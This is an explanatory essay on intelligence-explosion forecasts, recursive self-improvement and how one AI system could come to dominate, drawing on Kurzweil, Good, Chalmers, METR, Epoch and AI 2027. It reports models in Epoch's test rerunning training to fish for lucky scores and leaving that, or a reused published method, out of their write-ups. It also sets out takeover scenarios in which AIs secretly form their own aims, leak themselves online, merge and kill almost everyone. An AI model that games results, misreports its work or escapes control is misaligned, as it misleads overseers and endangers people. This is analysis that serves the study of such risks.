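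If the price of computing halves ten times, it falls to about a thousandth of its starting level. Total spending on computing then quadruples if the elasticity is 1.2 and drops to a quarter if it is 0.8. If the price keeps falling, computing either becomes nearly the whole economy or becomes almost free and stops adding to growth, while everything else carries on as before. Only an elasticity very close to 1 gives the steady growth of around 3% a year that people were used to, which is the sort of result economists call a knife-edge.

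Quiggin gave communications as an example of the faster path. Productivity there had grown by 4% or 5% a year for decades, but technical progress jumped to about 70% a year around 1990, as the sector became digital. A few years of such progress across the whole economy would make most existing calculations useless, even without a singularity. But he also saw a reason demand might stay close to the knife-edge. In problems like weather forecasting, each equal improvement requires multiplying the computing power, so exponentially cheaper computing brings only steady progress. Vinge's joke about Murphy and Moore follows the same logic.

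Kurzweil's law offers a reply. If medicine, manufacturing and transport turn into information technologies one after another, demand for computing will keep finding new uses. Quiggin thought that possible, and worth planning for even at a low probability, but he didn't see it happening in 2005. He had waited six weeks for his copy of the book to arrive from the United States, about as long as his great-grandfather would have waited. (A commenter objected that the delay was legal, since a local publisher or a licence to download would have solved it.)

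The figures since then mostly favour Quiggin. The Foundation for American Innovation's *kurzweilomics revisited* finds no general acceleration in real US economic growth from 2002 to 2024. Growth exceeded 3.5% only in 2004, at the start of the housing bubble, and in 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic. In his 2024 book, Kurzweil acknowledges a "productivity puzzle".

Quiggin (2026) republished the review on 19 October as *The Singularity has been postponed*, subtitled "Like fusion power, superhuman AI is 20 years away". Six weeks later, *The singularity and the knife-edge* (Quiggin, 2026) applied it to current investment in AI. The price of using AI models is falling fast and demand is growing fast, but Quiggin doubts that demand will grow enough to pay for the data centres. Though he says nobody can be sure, he thinks it somewhat more likely that AI will transform a few fields, such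 as coding and mathematics, and leave others largely unaffected, in which case investors will lose most of their money. His argument is about how far AI will spread, and it would hold even if the machines became as capable as Kurzweil expects.

### Scoring the predictions

Unlike most forecasters, Kurzweil has published long lists of dated predictions, and he has graded them himself. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* reports that in an early count he rated 89 of 108 predictions for 2009 from the 1999 book "entirely correct". In his fuller review of 2010, he counted 147 predictions for 2009 and judged 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. The first two groups make up the 86% that admirers often quote.

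Kurzweil's "essentially correct" category included predictions that he thought would come true within a few years. AI for Good, a United Nations programme, later quoted him as saying that 86% of his predictions were correct "to the year", which his own count contradicts. He also interpreted the wording of his predictions generously. He counted his prediction that people would commonly wear computers embedded in clothing and jewellery as correct partly because people carried devices in their shirt pockets and pinned iPods to their blouses.

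In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Stuart Armstrong (2013) split Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements, which nine volunteers rated on a five-point scale from true to false. They rated 42% true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false, and couldn't decide on the rest. A separate group of volunteers rated 30% true or weakly true and 57% false or weakly false. Luu graded a list of Kurzweil's predictions from Wikipedia and found 7% accurate.

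These numbers differ so much partly because the graders worked from different lists and divided them into individual predictions differently. A commenter on Armstrong's post cited a forecast that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel while local roads stayed conventional. Armstrong's method counted this as two predictions, so Kurzweil scored 50% on it despite being wrong about the intelligent roads, the only interesting part. No one knows what score a well-informed person would have got in 1999. Luu gave the physicist Michio Kaku 3% and the futurist Patrick Dixon 10% by the same strict standard, so Kurzweil's 7% is not unusually bad for a futurist.

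Kurzweil's longer-range forecasts were less accurate. When 34 volunteers later rated 105 of his statements about 2019, about half of their ratings were "false". His forecasts about virtual reality did especially badly. Another commenter on Armstrong's post noticed that Kurzweil overestimated changes in hardware and biology but did much better on software such as speech recognition and machine translation, though it often arrived late.

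Kurzweil's forecast for life expectancy was clearly wrong. In 2001 he wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and would be rising by more than a year every year within a decade. Luu puts the actual annual gain at the time at 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, much of it from poorer countries catching up. By 2016 Kurzweil had moved the forecast to 2029.

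### The 2029 forecast in late 2026

Kurzweil has not moved his date for human-level AI. Orf (2026) traces the forecast to 1999 in *Ljudi će dosegnuti singularnost u roku od 19 godina*, a *Popular Mechanics* article that a Croatian newspaper reprinted in November. His standard is demanding. *Machines of Loving Grace* quotes Kurzweil as saying that AI will be able to do everything that any human being can do, and in 2001 he included artistic talent, moving through the physical world and responding well to emotion. No machine can yet do all of this, and physical work is probably the largest gap.

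Even so, 2029 is no longer an extreme forecast. *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (jefftk, 2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, now expects an intelligence explosion to begin in 2027. Kurzweil's date falls between that and Quiggin's twenty years. If his date turns out to be right, it will only partly support his law, because affordable hardware fell behind his curve and the software did not come from scanning brains.

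## How AI that improves AI could speed up progress

In Kurzweil's law, people build tools that help them build better tools. Vinge adopted I. J. Good's argument that machines would take over this work. In this process, called recursive self-improvement, AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better.

### Good's argument and Chalmers's version

Good needed only a few sentences for the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). As premises and conclusions, it looks like this:

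1. An ultraintelligent machine can far surpass every person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. So there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

The last step of Good's argument doesn't follow from the others. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 10% better, which designs one that is 5% better, then 2.5%, and so on. Every machine improves on its maker and the process never ends, but the gains level off about 21% above the first machine. Or each gain might be the same size but take ten times as long as the one before. Good showed that improvement could continue, but an explosion also depends on how large the improvements are and how quickly they come.

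The philosopher David Chalmers rebuilt the argument more carefully. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "AI" for a machine of at least human intelligence, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. The argument is then:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
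3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

Each line of Chalmers's argument includes the condition "absent defeaters", which covers anything that might get in the way, such as a war or a decision to stop. Chalmers also allowed "soon after" to mean decades and "before long" to mean centuries, so someone could accept every line without expecting anything like a sudden explosion.

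The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers present the argument and complained, in an article for the technology-ethics institute IEET, that Chalmers would not define AI, AI+ or AI++. The published paper does define them, but only by comparison with people and mice, which ranks them without measuring how far apart they are. This matters most for the third premise, which Chalmers supports by assuming that a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Good's argument has the same gap, and nobody can check whether the gains are proportionate without a scale for measuring them.

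### Counting the doublings

Economists and AI forecasters have since developed a version of this idea that they can, in principle, compare with data. They replace intelligence with software quality, which is roughly how much useful AI work a fixed stock of chips can do. If software quality doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers of the same ability. Let r be the number of times software quality doubles each time the total research done on the problem doubles.

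To double software quality, researchers have to multiply cumulative research by 2^(1/r). The next doubling requires the same multiplication from a higher base, so it takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the last one. But if AI does all the research, each doubling of quality also doubles the workforce, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r)/2 = 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

With r = 2 and a first doubling of 12 months, the next four doublings take 8.5, 6, 4.2 and 3 months. The infinite series sums to 12/(1 − 0.707), or about 41 months. With r = 1, every doubling takes 12 months, and with r = 0.5, each takes twice as long as the last.

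| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Fifth doubling complete | Tenth doubling complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 34 months | 40 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 4 years | 6 years |
| 1 | 1 | 5 years | 10 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 7 years | 25 years |
| 0.5 | 2 | 31 years | 1,023 years |

This model already includes diminishing returns. At r = 1, each doubling takes twice as much research as the one before, but progress stays steady because the workforce doubles too. The loop slows only if the difficulty grows faster than the workforce. Even then, handing the research to machines could bring a one-off jump in speed before the slowdown began.

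Physical limits would stop the series at some point, and r would presumably fall as researchers used up the easy improvements. If r is above 1, progress accelerates until something outside the model stops it, which could happen after three doublings or after thirty.

### Estimates of r

Researchers usually estimate r by comparing how fast research on some kind of software grew in the past with how fast that software improved. If research input doubled every two years and efficiency doubled every year, r is about 2. In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) concluded from such evidence that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Forethought, the research group that published their paper, has elsewhere used a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for r, with a middle value of 1.2. Its forecasters thought there was about a 60% chance that automating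 AI research would produce more than three years of progress in less than one.

As the table shows, that range runs from an explosion within a few years to a process that nearly stops, and there are good reasons why nobody has narrowed it. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that the existing estimates come from years when computing power was also growing very fast, so some of the progress credited to better software may have come from the extra chips. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains when developers train with a lot of computing power but fairly small gains when they train with little. A laboratory with a fixed stock of chips would have gained much less from inventing it. The existing estimates also measure how much computing power developers need to train a model, although the number of AI systems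 doing research depends on how much they need to run one.

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Whitfill argue that experts disagree so much because the data and models are flawed, and that new experiments would help more than further analysis of old figures. For example, a company could give similar research teams different amounts of computing power and compare what they discover. Economists have also tested the growth models only on economies growing by a few percent a year, and those tests reveal little about how the models would behave at the much faster rates an explosion involves.

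### Chips and waiting

An AI researcher with an idea for a better training method usually has to test it, which takes chips and time. If the chips are already in use, adding a million researchers may only lengthen the wait for chips.

Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. If labour and computing power substitute easily for each other, more thinking can make up for fewer experiments. If the elasticity is near zero, the two are needed in fixed proportions, and extra labour alone achieves almost nothing. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first empirical estimate for leading AI companies. Their baseline model found that computing power and labour were strong substitutes, but when they accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments, the elasticity was about zero.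 Whether software improvements alone could produce an intelligence explosion therefore depends heavily on whether small experiments can show what will work in large models.

Training a new model from scratch also takes months. Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have historically reduced the computation needed for experiments and training runs. A developer who needs half as much computation to train a model can finish in half the time on the same chips, so this delay may shrink as the software improves. Researchers could also get better at extrapolating from small tests, or look for improvements that need no experiments. These workarounds are plausible, but nobody knows how much of the delay they would remove.

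The other possible bottleneck is people. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes between better software that lets a company run more copies of an AI researcher on each chip and better software that lets AI take over tasks only people could do before. If the tasks all depend on one another, more copies help less and less as long as people still have to do some of them. For example, if a programmer spends half the working day coding and the other half on work that more coding can't replace, coding infinitely fast would only double their output.

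### Longer tasks

It remains unclear whether AI has begun to speed up its own improvement. The best-known measure of progress is the time horizon, which comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. If a model completes half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour, its time horizon is one hour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that time horizons on METR's largely software-based tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, roughly a tenfold increase per year. The best public models had time horizons of about an hour in March 2025 and now reach up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks.

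A steady doubling time, however short, is not a sign of a runaway loop. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* does find acceleration on three measures, but these mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. This makes it easy to train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards them for correct answers. Epoch found no acceleration on another test, which models take without outside tools, although it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison.

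METR also tested models on work that requires judgment. When it asked them to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Automating AI research would require judging which experiments are worth running, which is more like these tasks than like fixing a program that either works or doesn't.

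In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compares forecasts based on the time horizons with data from inside OpenAI and Google. He finds that at an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured on its own work and 41 times as long as Google's, and that the gap is growing. Some gap is expected because real work is messier than a test, but one this large makes it hard to use the public curve to predict when research will be automated.

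### One company at twice the speed

The most direct evidence comes from inside Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Its *When AI builds itself* reports that engineers there merged about the same amount of code per day from 2021 to 2024. The amount began to rise in 2025, when Claude could run code instead of only suggesting it, and rose faster in 2026, when the models began working alone for longer. By the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

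Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to estimate how much that code increased research output. Kwa (2026) assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI has sped up nothing else. In a standard economic model, their output rises by a factor of the square root of 8, or about 2.8. If the new code is 1.83 times as long as the old for the same work, as one small experiment suggested, the factor drops to about 2. Overall progress also depends on chips, and by one estimate, multiplying labour by 2.8 makes progress only 1.77 times as fast. Kwa notes that some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

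METR then spent eleven weeks, from August to October 2026, studying Anthropic itself, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working there. They reviewed internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They also used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score to compare progress since October 2025 with progress in the earlier period starting in March 2024. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concludes that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

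METR's central estimate is that Anthropic's pace has risen by a factor of 1.9, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that different ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Unreleased models also affect the result, since Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that from the public models alone, someone could argue for a single jump in early 2026 and otherwise no change in pace.

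METR also found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks and the reasons for attributing so much to AI. Readers can partly check the benchmark trend, but they have to trust METR about its cause, which is the part relevant to whether AI is speeding up its own improvement.

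Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the study, thinks that doubling overall progress takes a much larger increase in research labour. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that models improve through both larger training runs and better methods. If only the methods are speeding up, they must be improving two to three times as fast to double the total. If discovering methods depends equally on labour and experiments, labour must have grown four to nine times, the square of that speed-up. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so she estimates that labour has grown around tenfold, which she compares to every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside.

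Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which fits. But self-reports deserve little weight here. In an earlier METR experiment that Kwa describes, programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

Cotra argues that naively extrapolating this acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the Forethought paper, is more cautious. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes a loop in which better models provide more research labour, that labour produces effective research, and the research produces better models. He thinks METR's findings are most informative about the first link, which is much stronger than he expected. They also rule out the view that a shortage of chips would cancel any gain in labour, since progress doubled without a matching acceleration in computing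 power. But chips might still become the limit later. Davidson now expects full automation of AI research sooner than before, though he says acceleration after that point "could go either way". Even without that acceleration, he expects automation to make progress two to three times as fast.

### Inventing a method

Anthropic's researchers still choose much of what the models work on. For Good's loop to run without people, AI would have to find new ideas as well as carry them out. In October 2026, Epoch AI tested whether two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, could invent a better way to train a language model after its initial training (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Each had 3,000 hours on a graphics processor and no internet access. Epoch compared the results with a method that human researchers had recently published, in which a model learns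 from its own earlier mistakes. Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Claude Fable 5 had seen this method.

Sol's method gave 35% of the human method's improvement on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. When Epoch compared scores after similar amounts of training time and excluded gains from luck, the figure was 15%. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 wrote in its notes that this was "purely to fish for better checkpoints", while Sol didn't mention the repeats in its write-up. If people have to check every result for problems like these, research can't speed up as much as one would expect from the number of AI researchers.

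Two newer models probably had the published method in their training data. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding it, though its output didn't disclose this, and Fable 5.1 abandoned an attempt to rebuild it. Neither matched the original, so implementing a known idea was also difficult. The test covers a single discovery, but its result agrees with two case studies in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. In those studies, AI agents did all the engineering on unpublished research questions, but the original researchers rejected both results. Owen and Bye still expect quick progress, since recent models do far better than those of a year ago would have.

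Epoch's failures and METR's doubling are compatible. A company can move twice as fast because AI writes its code and runs its experiments, while people still decide what to try and whether to believe the results. AI is then helping to improve AI, but the work left to people limits how fast that happens. The disagreement about the next few years is largely about how soon people's share of the work will shrink.

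### Harder ideas

The philosopher David Thorstad made the most thorough case against an intelligence explosion in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, which he circulated in 2022 and published in 2024. He argues that such an extraordinary claim needs strong evidence, which its defenders have not supplied. His main objection is that good ideas get harder to find, as with computer chips, where doubling the number of transistors now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

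That example is consistent with an accelerating loop, even though ideas did get harder to find. An 18-fold increase in research effort is a little over four doublings, and the number of transistors on a chip doubled about twenty times in the same four decades. On these figures, each doubling of effort came with almost five doublings of transistors, so r for chips is close to 5, far above the 1 that an accelerating loop requires. Software might improve much less than chips for each doubling of effort, and chip designers also had larger budgets and better computers every year.

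Thorstad is more persuasive about what the doublings achieve. Like Quiggin, he notes that exponentially better hardware has brought only steady gains in weather forecasting, and he says the same of chess. If doubling software quality produces twice as many AI researchers but no better ones, the feedback loop may stall at the first problem that requires more capable researchers.

When Thorstad wrote, AI did very little AI research. The 2026 evidence weakens any suggestion that the loop can't start, because METR attributes most of a large acceleration to the loop. But it doesn't show that the loop will run away. If Cotra is right, Anthropic needed about ten times the labour to make progress twice as fast, and one year of data from one company can't show whether r is above or below 1.

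### Missing details

Cal Newport, a computer scientist and writer, objects that nobody has explained how recursive self-improvement would work. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, published on 10 September, Newport (2026) calls the idea an old trope and "a rhetorical crutch" for people who want to discuss science-fiction scenarios without the technical details. He thinks nobody knows how to build a superintelligence or whether one is possible, and that making language models larger won't be nearly enough. Saying that the models will work it out for themselves doesn't explain how they would do it.

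This is a fair description of the older arguments. Chalmers's premises contain no mechanism. Good did propose one, based on a theory of how groups of brain cells represent meaning, but AI developers have made progress without it. The returns model also lacks a mechanism, since it relates research to progress without describing any of the discoveries.

Newport's argument is weaker if he means that there is nothing to examine. METR's assessment, published eight weeks after his article, estimates how much faster one company is moving and gives a margin of error. People can observe that AI is speeding up research without knowing what the research will find, just as people in 1970 could see chips improving without being able to describe the chips of 2010. But an observed doubling is still far from a superintelligence. Epoch's experiment tested whether models could invent the next method, the step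 Newport says is missing, and in October they couldn't.

### How many systems are in the loop

The model does not include the number of systems that go through the loop. In it, r describes how research turns into better software, whether the researchers all belong to one company or are rival models in twenty countries. Whether a fast loop would leave one winner depends on its speed and on other factors, such as how easily rivals can copy the leader's discoveries.

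## How one system could come to dominate the rest

Fast progress alone is not enough for one system to dominate. A project also has to get ahead, and its lead has to widen until the others no longer matter. Its capability then has to become power over the world, its owner (or the system itself) has to use that power to stop rivals from catching up, and its dominance has to last. If each of these five steps had an 80% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all five happening would be about 33%. Nobody knows the real probabilities, but some of the steps have much better support than others.

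### Advantage and rule

A singleton, as Bostrom (2005) defines it in *What is a Singleton?*, can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and can control the main features of its territory, such as taxes and who gets which land. A democratic world republic, a dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart would all qualify. Bostrom also includes a moral code that requires people to favour others who follow it, if it spreads until everyone finds it worthwhile to join.

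A singleton can be good, bad or neutral, and it can contain any number of agents with their own aims, as a liberal state does. An AI singleton might do so little that people would hardly notice it from day to day. All singletons share the ability to solve worldwide coordination problems, such as arms races.

Bostrom thinks intelligent life from Earth will more likely than not form a singleton eventually. He points to the long trend from bands of hunter-gatherers to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and international bodies. This forecast has no date and doesn't depend on an AI race, so someone could accept it and still reject the story of one laboratory taking over.

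For the laboratory story, Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* uses the term "decisive strategic advantage". Katja Grace's reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, *Superintelligence 7* (2014), describes it as a level of technological and other advantages enough for complete world domination. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that the advantage needed depends on the opposition, since a technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

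Someone can have such an advantage without using it. From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. One of Grace's readers thought it could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942. The American government never tried, so nobody knows which reader was right.

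### What a three-month lead is worth

In past technology races, the leading project was typically a few months to a few years ahead of the next one, according to Grace's summary. Suppose an AI company has a lead of three months. METR's time horizons, which measure the length of tasks AI can handle, double every 3.6 months, so three months of progress multiplies them by 2^(3/3.6), or about 1.8. This factor stays the same as long as the doubling time does. Being able to handle tasks 1.8 times as long could win the company many customers, but would hardly let it dominate the world.

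The same three months are worth much more if capability doubles faster:

| Time for capability to double | Worth of a three-month lead | Worth of a one-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.3 times | 1.1 times |
| 3.6 months | 1.8 times | 1.2 times |
| 1 month | 8 times | 2 times |
| 2 weeks | about 90 times | 4.5 times |
| 1 week | about 8,000 times | 20 times |

The leader's capability lead in this table grows because more progress fits into each month, although its lead in calendar time does not grow. A decisive advantage therefore depends on doubling times that keep shrinking, as they do in the returns model when r is above 1.

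Doubling times have so far shrunk only modestly. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a fictional but detailed forecast, cites earlier METR figures of seven months for 2019 to 2024 and four months after that. The latest figure, 3.6 months, is not much shorter. Some of the apparent change also comes from better measurement. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and Lifland cut his to 4.5, partly because METR had revised its method.

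If the rival copies enough to stay only one month behind, the leader is 20 times ahead instead of 8,000, even with weekly doublings. A ceiling on capability would also limit the leader's advantage, because the rival would reach the ceiling three months after the leader. The leader would have to use even an enormous advantage before then.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano, who contributed a section to Grace's post, doubts that a small group could get far enough ahead. He argues that groups with a new technology usually sell it to everyone else, because it is worth more when more people use it. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become roughly 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. That would require a lead of four years if capability doubled every 3.6 months, or a little over three months if it doubled every week.

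One of Grace's readers objected that the team wouldn't have to outproduce the whole economy, only overpower the world's main armies. Christiano answered that a 1,000-fold gain would still leave the team smaller than the world's militaries. His estimate depends on the team's size. By the same reckoning, a company that spent $100 billion a year would need only a 100-fold gain.

### The debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky

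Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this at length on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in late 2008. They debated again in person at the trading firm Jane Street in June 2011, according to LessWrong Wiki's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. An ebook of the same name (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the blog posts and a transcript. "Foom" is their word for a sudden, runaway rise in an AI's capability.

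Yudkowsky and Hanson both expected machine minds to transform the world quickly. Yudkowsky thought a single project's AI might improve itself so fast, within weeks or even hours, that it could overpower everyone else. Hanson instead expected the growth to take place across a whole economy. He thought it would most likely start with brain emulation, software that copies a particular human brain, because cheap copies of skilled workers would upend the labour market.

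Hanson's main evidence was economic history. By his estimates, the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years under hunting and gathering, every 1,000 years under farming and every 15 years under industry. Another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to weeks or months. But farming and industry both spread. Britain industrialised first and became very powerful, yet other countries copied its methods and some overtook it. Hanson also thought latecomers had gained more from industry than from farming, because knowledge travelled more easily.

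Yudkowsky replied that all these economies ran on the same human brain, so data from them can't show what happens once minds begin to redesign themselves. He preferred to compare people with chimpanzees. A human brain is three or four times as large as a chimpanzee's, and natural selection produced the difference within a few million years, with no sign that further gains were becoming much harder. Humans went on to build cities, and chimpanzees now survive only where people let them.

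Hanson thought people stood apart mainly because of culture, the ability to pass on discoveries so that others could add to them. No single clever human took over the world, and humans gained power as a species. Both readings fit the facts, but chimpanzees can't copy or buy human inventions. Their fate shows how much a gap in ability matters between groups that can't exchange ideas, whereas rival AI companies can exchange them.

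Much of the debate was therefore about whether AI projects could trade what they learned. Hanson thought an AI would consist of many useful parts, most of them knowledge, and that a project which refused to exchange parts with others would fall behind. He gave the example of Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, who in the 1960s built computer tools that were supposed to help his team build better tools. The tools were excellent, but other people adopted them and the team never gained a large lead over the rest of the world.

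Yudkowsky pointed out that the AI programs of 2008 could share very little of what they had learned, because each represented knowledge in its own way. He also thought that a mind's basic design mattered more than its stock of knowledge, and that one project could discover a better design on its own. Hanson disagreed. In a passage that Grace quotes, he recalled that in nine years as an AI researcher he "never saw an architecture choice make a huge difference", relative to other reasonable choices.

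Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky has conceded since. In 2014 Hanson responded to Bostrom's book with a post titled "I Still Don't Get Foom". In 2017 DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, without any human games, and beat all its predecessors. Yudkowsky took this as support for his view of design. Hanson replied that a board game is weak evidence about the many different tasks in an economy. Yudkowsky has said that neural networks scaled and generalised much faster and earlier than in the picture he argued for in 2008, and he regards this as a warning that reality may be more extreme than his views.

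Yudkowsky and Hanson both got something important wrong. Nobody has emulated a human brain, and language models acquired a very wide range of skills from one general design and a great deal of text, which fits Yudkowsky's view better than Hanson's. But events so far favour Hanson on whether one project would keep its discoveries to itself, since researchers at Google published that design, the transformer, in 2017 and competitors were free to use it. A small team also can't build a frontier model without an enormous number of chips.

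### A race that narrows

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, follows a race in which the number of contenders keeps falling. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, and his four co-authors describe a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose rivals start three to nine months behind. It uses its best models mainly to improve its own research. The authors measure the benefit by how many times faster its algorithms improve than they would without AI:

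| Date in the scenario | OpenBrain's speed-up | Its rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | 1.5 | Several match its previous public model |
| January 2027 | 3 | Chinese spies steal its new model in February |
| June 2027 | 10 | Other American companies are about six months behind in July |
| August 2027 | 25 | The Chinese company DeepCent is two months behind, with a speed-up of 10 |
| September 2027 | 50 | DeepCent is three months behind by November |

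When progress in algorithms is 25 times faster than usual, two months bring more than four years' worth. The other American companies ask for regulation to slow OpenBrain, but by then it has the president's support. Officials draw up a plan to take the trailing companies' data centres and give them to OpenBrain, which would raise its share of the world's computing power from 20% to 50%, compared with DeepCent's 10%. The theft in February keeps DeepCent in the race for a while, but after security tightens it has to train its later models itself.

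Given all this, it is surprising that OpenBrain, despite its lead, never defeats DeepCent. In the ending where nobody slows down, both countries have superhuman AI by early 2028, and both systems have secretly developed aims of their own. After an arms build-up, the two systems negotiate a treaty under which a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, replaces them both. People think Consensus-1 will serve both nations, but it serves a compromise between the two AIs' aims. It has no rival, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone.

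The singleton in this ending comes from a merger. The merger works only if each side can check that the other is replacing its old system, and can build a successor that reliably keeps to the bargain. According to the scenario, building such a successor is impossible today but should become easy once someone has solved the problem of controlling superintelligence. Rodriguez and Cox, writing in August 2026, summarise the scenario's two endings as human extinction and an irreversible concentration of power.

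The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) no longer treats a single American leader as the obvious assumption. It notes that several companies were competing for the lead at the start of 2026, and it gives OpenBrain two American rivals only one month behind. The field still narrows. One rival absorbs the other, and the president, fearing a loss to China, then forces OpenBrain to sell most of its computing power to the merged company. In China, DeepCent's model secretly joins forces with stolen copies of OpenBrain's. But OpenBrain's model also leaks itself onto the internet and offers its services to dozens of governments, so more places run a powerful AI than before.

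Scenarios like these can show that a sequence of events is internally consistent, but not that it is likely. The number of competitors falls in both scenarios, but because the same group produced them, this agreement is not independent confirmation. They do suggest that governments and mergers might remove competitors sooner than a lead in research would.

Parts of *AI 2027* can now be tested. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure later raised to about 75%. After METR's study of Anthropic, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculated that the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the scenario. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues now think an AI that could replace a company's whole human research staff will probably arrive in 2027, unless people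 deliberately slow down. These comparisons are about speed, and four companies could still be level with one another even if progress keeps to the scenario's timetable.

### Capability is not yet power

Even if one company got far ahead, its model would still be a program in a data centre, in a world that mostly runs on older machines, laws and habits. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that the speed at which people and organisations change will limit AI's effects more than AI's capabilities will. For example, AI may well find new drugs faster, but testing them on patients takes years. They accept that AI could be transformative, but reject the belief that a superintelligence would remove all such obstacles. They think this belief lets people ignore questions about organisations and regulation.

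Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when developers build it. Many of the limits on an AI's power are outside the AI, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. Their original essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, compares AI with electricity. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because they had to change their buildings and ways of working. If adoption is that slow, a three-month lead will be over before most of the world has installed the leader's product.

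But a superintelligence could become a singleton before hospitals and factories adopted it, if it won a few important contests, for example by disabling its rivals' computers. Slow institutions might make this easier, because they are also slow to improve their defences. Christiano thought in 2014 that a sophisticated AI might do fairly well in an all-out conflict because the world was completely unprepared, but he expected the world to be better prepared by the time anyone could build one.

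An AI might also take over through existing institutions. Grace's readers discussed Hernán Cortés and Francisco Pizarro, who each brought down an empire of millions with a few hundred Spanish soldiers. Some objected that the Spanish owed much of their success to disease and many local allies. Years before *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo answered that an AI could have allies too. Its takeover might look like a war between human factions, in which the AI advises one side and somehow ends up in charge.

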